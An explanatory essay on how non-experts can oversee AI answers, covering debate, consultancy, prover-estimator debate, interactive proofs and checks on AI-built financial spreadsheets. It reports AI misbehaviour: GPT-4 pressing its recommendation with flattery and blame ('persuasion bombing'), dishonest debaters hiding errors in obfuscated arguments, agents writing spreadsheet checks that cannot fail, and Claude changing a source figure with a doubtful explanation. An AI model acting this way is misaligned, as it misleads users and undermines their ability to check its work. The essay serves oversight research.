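Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, so its defender must make another false statement each time the opponent challenges it, until one is simple enough for the judge to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) compare this to the board game Go, where people can easily see who has won even though no human can tell the best program which move to play.

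Suppose the junior doctor wants to know whether her 82-year-old patient should take 5 mg or 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day. One debater argues for 5 mg, the standard dose, because too little would leave the patient at risk of a stroke. The other replies that the US label halves the dose for patients who meet two of three conditions. It argues that this patient meets two because she is over 80 and her blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work poorly, is above the limit of 1.5 mg/dL. The first debater objects that her creatinine was only 1.3, and the second answers that this result is a year old and last week's was 1.7. The doctor can settle the dispute by checking the label and last week's blood test, even if she had never heard of the rule.

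The same debate could have been less useful. If the first debater had cited a study in which patients on the lower dose had more strokes, and the second had called the study biased, the doctor would have had to judge a dispute about research methods. Irving and his co-authors themselves asked whether people would understand the debates.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question the system. The assigned answer is sometimes false.

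### When debaters know something the judge doesn't

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early experiments on debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the text but hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges in this set-up, and helped more when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive.

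Debate can help when the text is hidden from the judge, because a debater can quote a passage the judge has never seen. If software confirms that the quotation is genuine, the judge has gained evidence. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when no text was hidden, judges did not consistently do better after a debate than when they answered directly. A one-round debate also made no clear difference to the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study.

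A patient or a junior doctor can usually open the same guideline as the AI but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. The hidden-text experiments don't test whether debate can supply that knowledge.

### What happened when people judged debates

Carro and colleagues relied on the difference in knowledge between judges and debaters instead of hiding text from the judges. They analysed answers from 507 online participants, and the debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The questions came from ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. In the main debate experiment, each participant saw two statements, one true and one false, and chose one. They then read a debate, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

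In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and then decided they were not viable. The debater arguing for the true statement cited the passenger jet Concorde and the ban of 1973. Its opponent wrote that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. Both accounts sounded confident, and readers had no way to check them unless they remembered Concorde.

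The researchers also asked each person about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They balanced the sample so that about half of the participants started with a false belief, and they had written the false statements to fit those beliefs. This is why the debate group's accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
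|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after (out of 100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled. Most of the gain came from people who started with the false belief. But only 44% of them chose the true statement after the debate, compared with 70% of the others.

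The final score of 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and with 92 people the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 68%. Two other groups, with 232 people in all, also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the plausible range for the final score is 53% to 64%. The combined result is better evidence that people who read debates do better than guessing, but the gain is about 10 points, compared with 16 in the group of 92.

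The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. There was also no control group that answered the question twice with nothing to read in between, so we can't tell how much people's guesses shift on their own.

Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy by combining several people's answers. After the experiments, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, with only two fewer groups correct. The weighted vote was right in 44% of the groups where most members had started with the false belief, compared with 86% of the other groups.

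When another 127 people discussed the debate in small groups, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Weaker AI models gained little as judges. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of the facts. They also used instructions to give AI judges false beliefs, again with mixed results.

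Gemini 3 Flash, one of the AI judges, was right 92.9% of the time before reading any debate, so a person who copied its answers would have done far better than one who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can be sure that the AI is giving its honest best answer. When there is good reason to trust the AI, asking it directly is quicker and more accurate.

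### Questioning a single chatbot

Most chatbot users are in a consultancy, where they get one answer from one system and, if they doubt it, question the same system. In Carro's experiment, people in a consultancy changed their answers more often (34 of 80) than people who read debates (23 of 92). The consultancy group moved towards the truth about as often as away from it, and became much more confident either way.

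A real chatbot usually tries to give the right answer, whereas Carro's consultant had to defend whichever answer it was given. Real chatbots will therefore lead users towards the truth more often than the consultant led participants there. But when a chatbot is wrong, its user has nobody to point out what it left out.

Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied what happens when professionals try to check a chatbot's work by questioning it. In the study, 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*). Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the conversations of 72 who tried to validate the model's output, which included a total of 4,339 prompts.

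The model mostly defended its recommendation, and did so harder the more the consultants pushed. At first it added statistics and analysis that supported its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested data. If a consultant persisted, the model apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its conclusion. After further questions it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion, then blamed the consultant: "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

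The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The model may partly be doing what people asked, since a request to justify a recommendation invites more arguments for it. In a comment on the study, Downes notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that stands by its recommendation isn't necessarily making a mistake. Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in to bad advice.

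Even so, a chatbot's reply to a challenge is weak evidence about the original answer. The extra statistics come from the same system and need checking too. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, ask for neutral answers instead of confident ones, and have a separate AI raise counterarguments. A user can get something like a debate by giving the answer to a different company's chatbot and asking for the best case against it. The second chatbot may also object to a correct answer, so its objections are useful mainly when they point to something the user can look up, like last week's blood test.

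### Letting the AIs settle their disagreement

Debaters have to defend their side even if the other one convinces them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this rule and borrows from human mediation. Two AI experts answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise or step on which the dispute depends. Each expert then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five rounds, until they agree or are left with a narrow point for the judge. In the apixaban case, the crux would be which blood test is the latest.

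Jiang and colleagues tested judges on 620 cases in which two AI experts had given different answers to a very hard multiple-choice question. The judges were small AI models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B), not people. On average, they were right 49.2% of the time after a debate and 62.1% after the experts had tried to resolve their disagreement. The difference was 21.3 percentage points with one pair of experts and 4.3 with the other.

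However, the judges rarely had to settle a disagreement. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judges nearly always accepted the agreed answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, only 12 of 619 disputes were still open at the end. The experiment therefore shows that AI experts can often persuade each other of the right answer, but it hardly tests whether a weaker judge can settle the crux of a disagreement.

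When the two AI experts started with different answers and then agreed, their shared answer was wrong on more than a third of these questions, though a non-expert might find such agreement very reassuring. The judges almost always followed the agreed answer, so most of their errors must be cases in which both experts had settled on a wrong one. Always taking the first answer of the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a non-expert may not know which expert is stronger.

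When the judges saw only the two experts' separate arguments, without any interaction, they scored 57.0%. This is lower than with the collaborative method but higher than with debate, so the debaters' replies to each other seem to have lowered these weak judges' scores overall. With stronger AI judges, debate did slightly better than the collaborative method.

### Flaws that neither side can find

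Debate relies on the honest debater to find the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters and judges in which the honest debater often could not do this. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but not which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

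Their simplest example concerns a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers but doesn't reveal them, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, then splits this into two claims, that it has none below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one of these is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor. If the opponent picks one anyway, the dishonest debater splits it again, and most of the pieces are true.

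The same thing can happen with a company valuation that rests on 200 assumptions, one of them badly wrong. The opponent may know that the total is too high, because similar companies sell for half as much, but not which assumption is wrong. A judge who checks ten assumptions at random has a 5% chance of finding the bad one.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. They don't need to know where the argument fails.

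The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Whether or not the argument contains a mistake, one debater vouches for it, the other insists that there is a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

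The 2018 proposal avoided this problem in theory by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2024 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues drops that assumption and has a person check only a small, fixed number of steps in an argument. For a long legal contract, this could mean showing a person a few sentences. However, somebody has to write out the complete argument in full detail.

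*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the two sides different jobs. The *prover* splits a claim into smaller ones. The *estimator* estimates how likely these are to be true, separately and in combination, but doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on the chosen claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

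In the last round, the prover's score depends on the estimator's probability p and the person's verdict v, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover scores v − p if it called p too low, p − v if it called p too high, and 0 if it called p about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the prover scores similarly for spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

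Suppose the prover's argument needs ten claims to be true, but one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the argument must fail. If the prover picks a claim at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator can defeat the argument without knowing which claim is false.

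An estimator could also give a 90% chance to each claim from an honest prover whose ten claims are all true. This prover knows they are true, so it can say 90% is too low and gain 0.1 every time. But if the argument needs 1,000 claims, the estimator can give each a 99.9% chance, and the prover gains only 0.001 each time. The more claims an argument needs, the harder it is to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one.

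The guarantee for an honest prover therefore assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that is lower for more stable arguments. For an argument that needs all ten of its claims, ρ is 10.

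Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn the claim that most studies support the drug, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Medical evidence often accumulates this way. The valuation is less stable if one bad assumption about growth can ruin it.

If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe choice because an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, using computation comparable to the prover's. But Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or stable enough to check this way.

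The work is a mathematical proof, not an experiment, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem. The estimator has to consider every combination of true and false claims, 1,024 for ten claims and about a billion for thirty, so each step can contain only a few claims. The proof assumes that the human judge's verdict in the last round is correct, so a debater that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes could still win.

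## Can a long argument be split into checks a non-expert can carry out?

Debate needs two AI systems, but a person can also test the claims of a single system that may be dishonest. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1985 under the name *interactive proofs*. A powerful *prover* claims that something is true, and a much weaker *verifier*, who couldn't have worked it out alone, asks questions that will probably expose the claim if it is false.

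Suppose a wine taster claims that two wines differ, but her friend can't taste any difference. He tosses a coin out of her sight to choose one of the wines, pours her a glass and asks which it is. They repeat this ten times. If the wines are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right all ten times is about 1 in 1,000. If she gets all ten right, her friend has good grounds for believing that the wines differ, even though he still can't taste the difference.

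Such a procedure needs two properties. *Soundness* means the verifier will probably reject a false claim, whatever the prover answers. *Completeness* means the verifier will probably accept a true claim if the prover answers honestly. A verifier who rejects everything has perfect soundness but no completeness, which is an extreme case of under-reliance.

### Checking a product without working it out

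In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check of this kind for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications for two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. Suppose an AI claims that a matrix C is the product of two such matrices, A and B. The verifier draws a random vector r, a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, then computes Br and A(Br) and compares the result with Cr. This takes about three million multiplications, and if AB = C, the two results always match.

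Suppose, for example, that A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. So does (1, 1), which gives (41, 93) and (41, 94). With (1, 0) or (0, 0), the results match, so the check misses the error.

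Two of the four possible vectors expose this error, and at least half will expose an error in a wrong matrix of any size. Let D be AB − C, and suppose its entry in row i and column j isn't zero. Changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the ith number in Dr by that entry, so at most one of the two choices can make the ith number zero. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which is less than 1 in 1,000 for ten rounds.

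The AI has to supply C before the verifier draws the vector r. Otherwise, if r were (1, 0), the AI could put anything in the second column of C without failing the check.

### When the person and the AI both make mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which is reasonable for a computer but not for a person. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for mistakes by both the person and the AI.

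The running example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. In each round, the organiser asks a question, such as whether a speaker called Lee can attend two sessions. The AI points to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the schedule. If the check passes, the organiser gains some evidence and asks another question. The organiser accepts the schedule once there is enough evidence, and rejects it if the rounds run out first. Asking the AI to explain something uses up a round but adds no evidence.

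The amount of evidence depends on two numbers, and a third affects whether a true claim survives:

- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person performs correctly (1/2 for Freivalds' check).
- **c** is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly.
- **a** is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer to the question.

A person who makes a mistake in a check might pass any claim, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this bound. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim.

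Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds. The person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers. If the claim is true and the AI is honest, the person accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed. Neither bound requires the rounds to be independent.

For example, let δ be 5%, so that the evidence has to reach 20. If the person checking never makes a mistake, the claim must pass five Freivalds checks, because 2^5, or 32, is the first power of 2 above 20. If the person performs each check correctly only 90% of the time, a false claim could pass a round with probability 0.55, so six checks are needed. But even if the AI always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives all six is only 0.9^6, or 53%. Adding checks lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but raises the risk of rejecting a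 true one. With a checker this unreliable, no number of checks can guarantee that the first risk is at most 5% and the second at most, for instance, 20%.

### When small checks beat one large check

In this model, several small checks are better than one large check if they meet both error targets and the large check misses at least one. The person spends the same total effort either way, so each small check gets only a share of it. A true claim also has to pass every small check. The small checks therefore have to be enough easier than the large one to make up for both disadvantages.

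Zhang and colleagues work this out for two 20-by-20 matrices, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices in full would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes, but under the paper's assumptions about human error, it could accept 6.2% of false claims, while accepting at least 93.8% of true ones. Five Freivalds checks accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones, which meets both targets. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six could reject too many true ones.

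The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its figures improve to 3.4% and 96.6%, and it meets both targets too. Nobody has measured the necessary reliability in people, and an average from a user study wouldn't be enough, because the bound has to hold even when an AI gives truthful answers in a form that is hard to check.

Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations without human participants. One AI model questioned another about its answers, without following the prescribed checks or the rule for accepting answers. On 198 hard science questions, the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 harder questions, Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25.0% of the right ones. Questioning an AI evidently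 does little to help a verifier who doesn't know enough to choose good questions.

### How many entries should a person check?

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI lists 1,000 payments in a report, and a non-expert can check each one against its invoice. If at least 10% of the entries are wrong, a randomly chosen entry has at most a 90% chance of being correct. The chance that 29 random checks find no errors is then at most 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. The non-expert is therefore very likely to find an error after checking less than 3% of the entries.

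This assumes perfect checks. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct entry 2% of the time, and one rejected entry is enough to reject the report, a completely accurate report passes all 29 checks only about 56% of the time (0.98^29). Checking each rejected entry a second time would raise that to about 99%, if the second check is equally reliable and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. But a checker who misunderstands what counts as a valid invoice will probably misjudge the same entry twice.

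Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single wrong entry in the thousand, since the 29 checks have only a 2.9% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to look up 950 entries and would wrongly reject about 19 correct ones. Freivalds' check avoids this weakness, though nobody has an equivalent for the sentences of a treatment plan. Each round combines all the entries of the matrix, so it has at least a 50% chance of exposing even a single wrong number.

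The conference schedule has the same problem. Suppose it has to satisfy 100 requirements and breaks one. If the organiser draws requirements at random, with repeats allowed, and performs 90% of the checks correctly, they need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If only one check in five is a random draw and the rest follow up suspicious answers, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up checks are not guaranteed to find anything. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker.

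Whether sampling is good enough depends on how much harm one error can do. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves a version of this for a single AI whose work relies on many human judgements. If the result would stay the same even with a small share of those judgements wrong, a person can verify it by spot checks. The smaller that share, the more checks are needed. If the result depends on every judgement, an earlier proof shows that no general shortcut exists. The requirement that the result tolerate some wrong judgements is close to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, but there is no second AI.

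Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. That helps with occasional slips, but not with a knowledge gap they all share.

### What happened when people judged single steps

Most arguments aren't lists of separate claims that can each be checked against a document. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an ordinary argument by looking at one step at a time, a method called *factored evaluation*.

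An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Participants who hadn't read the review saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

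The participants could identify some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the overall verdict depended on how the researchers combined the estimates. With the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Arguments split into about four steps didn't do clearly better than arguments with only one.

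Splitting often failed because the important evidence was missing from the step or spread across the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under one setting, they had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

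Some failures came from ordinary mistakes the experts had made in building several of the arguments, and Ought described the experiment as exploratory. But a later experiment with a better-defined task also found little benefit from splitting.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked ten factual claims with AI advice that was right on seven of them. Each claim consisted of three smaller facts. People who judged the whole claim at once were right 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who first judged the three facts separately, using the same documents. When people also had to rate how useful each document was, accuracy fell to 62%, and they reported a higher mental load.

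The researchers see a benefit from splitting when the AI's advice was misleading, but the results for the three claims where this happened are mixed. Accuracy rose from 9% to 26% on one and fell from 33% to 15% on another, and the average across the three barely changed (34.0% and 34.4%). The researchers also selected claims that the AI had split correctly, and a real user couldn't count on the AI to do that.

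When the AI's advice was wrong, people who already had the right answer kept it 47% of the time if they saw the AI's steps but didn't have to do the checks, compared with 73% if they saw only its final verdict. Seeing the steps may have made the advice look more carefully reasoned than it was.

Breaking solutions into small steps helped people check arithmetic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find planted errors in solutions to school problems. They succeeded 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 85.6% of the time with a diagram of linked steps, and were about seven seconds faster per problem with the diagram.

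These solutions had only four to seven steps, and the problem stayed on the screen throughout. The displays also added summaries and colour-coding, so the splitting may not have caused the gain. Because nine in ten solutions in the collection contained an error, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

Another approach is to split off only the doubtful points and keep the whole argument in view. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI model search mathematical solutions for possible errors, then judge whether each one was real and serious. The model was better at judging a specific possible error than at judging whether a whole solution was valid (0.90 against 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The two tests used different items, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit exactly. The study also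 didn't use human judges, though people may well find a specific objection easier to assess.

### Which medical and financial claims can be split?

A claim splits well when someone can list everything it requires, check each item without knowing much about the others, and combine the results by a simple rule. The conference organiser writes the full list of requirements before questioning the AI. For many medical and financial decisions, nobody can write a full list.

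| Claim | Checks a non-expert could do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This discharge list matches the hospital's prescriptions | Compare every drug and dose with the record | Whether the prescriptions were right |
| Fewer than 10% of these payments lack an invoice | Look up a random sample | Whether any particular payment is valid |
| This patient qualifies for the lower apixaban dose | Compare her age, weight and latest creatinine with the label | Whether she should take the drug at all |
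| She should stay on a blood thinner after two falls | Confirm the falls and the cited trials | How to weigh a stroke against a bleed |
| This company is worth £40 million | Trace past figures to the accounts | Whether the growth forecast is reasonable |

The discharge list needs a complete check because one wrong dose can be fatal. The claim about invoices tolerates a few errors, so checking a sample is enough. Reviewing the valuation spreadsheet step by step can catch faulty arithmetic, but the growth and cost forecasts may still be inconsistent with each other even if each is sensible on its own.

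Doctors have a similar difficulty when they judge answers one sentence at a time. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, some as a whole and some sentence by sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, but their agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. They agreed fairly little either way about whether an answer communicated the risks, perhaps because no single sentence shows that a warning is missing.

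Physicians who agree can still share a mistake. The sentence ratings also took about 460 seconds per answer instead of 240. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave similar scores to rating six. Rating fewer sentences makes sense for comparing AI systems, but a patient who checks half the sentences in an answer she received may skip a dangerous one.

### Asking the model for a checklist

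If nobody has a list of checks, the AI could write one. Cunningham proposes asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. Programmers already do this when they ask for a program and tests for it. An insurance claim could come with a list of the questions it has to answer, and an insurer's decision could come with the closest precedents it should match. The user or a separate AI could then go through the list.

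For the apixaban dose, a useful checklist would send the junior doctor to the drug's label and the patient's latest blood test. An item such as "the recommendation reflects current evidence" would be nearly useless. She would probably tick it whether or not the dose was right, so q in the model by Zhang and colleagues would be close to 1.

The more serious weakness is that the AI being checked also writes the checklist. If its answer leaves out the patient's kidneys, its checklist probably will too, and she could tick every box even though the prescription is dangerous. A list from the drug's label, a tax form or a clinical protocol is safer because it doesn't depend on the answer. Where no such list exists, the user can ask a different company's model to write one from the question alone.

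## How can someone check a financial model built by an AI?

A spreadsheet splits a calculation into small steps, one per cell, so it should be easier to check than most medical advice. A *financial model* is a set of linked formulas that turns assumptions, such as prices and growth rates, into a forecast or a valuation. Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to forecast her cash for January to March. She tells it that the café has £5,000 in the bank on 1 January, sells £300 of food and drink a day, spends 40% of sales on ingredients, and pays £100 a day in wages. The café gains £80 a day, so it should have £12,200 after 90 days.

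If an AI agent makes a mistake in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet will probably look just as good. Cells normally display results, not the formulas behind them, and a wrong result is formatted like a right one. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cost of $100 a day, which comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. A model that divides the yearly $36,500 by 12 shows $3,041.67 for both months, yet its yearly total is correct.

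In the other example, the task asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's standard function for this calculation, NPV, gives the value on 31 December 2026. The date matters because cash is worth less the longer investors have to wait for it. If investors require a return of 10% a year, a company worth £40 million on the earlier date is worth about £42.2 million 201 days later. A reader could not detect the mistake from the £40 million figure alone.

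### What MBABench-2.0 found

Both examples are illustrations from the paper on MBABench-2.0, a benchmark released in October 2026. In each of its 101 tasks, an AI agent receives instructions and assumptions and must build a financial model from scratch. The longest task would take a modeller with about three years' experience an estimated 33 hours. To pass, an agent has to answer all the task's questions correctly and break no more than eight of the other criteria, with stricter limits on the important ones. There are 129 criteria, though some don't apply to every task. The best of more than 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

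The pass rate was 16%, but agents got the numbers right much more often. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest tasks. More than a quarter of the criteria concern formatting, such as showing negative numbers in parentheses. There is no human score for comparison. Another AI model judged most of the criteria, and it missed about 11% of the faults that experts found in 12 of the workbooks (spreadsheet files), so the true pass rate may be below 16%.

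The agent had misread the instructions in 44% of the wrong answers. One agent's model had staff receiving their full monthly salary twice a month. In another 28%, the agent lacked professional judgement. These two causes accounted for 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures, and few of their failures came from errors in building the spreadsheet.

The café owner can catch some misreadings because she knows what she asked for and roughly what she pays her staff. Errors of judgement are harder for her to catch. For example, one agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, and a person would need some accounting knowledge to see why that matters.

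### What makes a workbook checkable

Poeltl and colleagues found that AI-built workbooks were often hard to audit. On harder tasks, the agents wrote long formulas with many nested functions, which made errors difficult to locate. Unclear spreadsheets can be expensive even when people build them. In 2008, confusion over a spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it intended.

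Several of the benchmark's criteria describe a workbook that another person can follow. Inputs should be in one place, and each should appear once, with a label, a unit and a source. The café owner can then compare four cells with her notes. Formulas should refer to those cells rather than contain the numbers themselves. If the agent types 0.4 into each month's ingredients formula, the owner has to open every formula to find it, and she may miss one when the percentage changes.

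A formula that nests more than about three functions should be split into several shorter ones. The same formula should run across all the months so that exceptions stand out. Each month's closing cash should become the next month's opening cash. The workbook should also include rows that check whether totals agree and one flag that shows whether any check has failed.

That flag can be wrong too. In dozens of workbooks it showed "OK" even though some of the tests behind it were broken. In one workbook, the flag's formula counted only cells containing the word "FAIL", so it missed tests that had crashed and displayed an error code. Other tests could never fail. One agent set its forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

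Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili point out in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) that people with minimal training can check much of a model's layout. Excel can display formulas instead of results, which shows whether the inputs have their own cells and whether the formulas contain typed-in numbers. Checking that the calculations are right is much harder, and a tidy workbook can still contain errors. A correct workbook can also be awkward to use. The only agent to answer all 130 questions in one difficult MBABench-2.0 task had typed the dates and the ten-year horizon into its model, so anyone who wanted a different period would have to rebuild parts of it.

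### Five checks on the café's forecast

There are five checks that a non-expert can carry out on a small model. Suppose the café's forecast contains one of these errors:

- The agent enters ingredients as 45% of sales instead of 40%, so the forecast ends at £10,850.
- The formula for March's closing cash leaves out wages, so the forecast ends at £15,300.
- The agent divides the yearly wages by 12 instead of counting days, so the forecast ends at £12,075.
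- The café owes £2,000 in tax in March, but the owner forgot to mention it. The forecast ends at £12,200, and the café will really have £10,200.

| Check | Ingredients at 45% | March wages left out | Wages spread evenly | Tax bill forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: does opening cash plus all sales minus all costs equal closing cash? | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Reconciliation: do the inputs match the owner's notes? | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
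| Sample: does March come out the same by hand, using the sheet's inputs? | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Changed input: does closing cash fall if wages rise by £10 a day? | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rebuild: does a new model made from the notes give the same answer? | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |

A balance check finds inconsistencies in the spreadsheet. In a full company model, it usually tests whether assets equal liabilities plus owners' equity. The model will still balance if a wrong figure is carried through it consistently.

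Reconciliation catches wrong inputs, and AI agents sometimes change them. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave Anthropic's Excel tool five business problems for which they already had trusted models. The tool's models were correct except that, in the most complex case, it had changed one of the source figures, which altered the result only in the sixth significant digit. When they asked why, Claude replied that the change made the calculation more stable. Grossman, an expert in that kind of calculation, didn't believe it, but notes that someone without the expertise might have. The case contained 101 figures, few enough to compare every one with the source, whereas a random sample could easily have missed the changed one.

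Recalculating a sample can only find errors in the part the checker picks. If the owner had recalculated January, she would have missed the error in March's formula. She also has to base her calculation on what the figures mean, because if she copies the agent's method and divides the yearly wages by 12, she will repeat its mistake.

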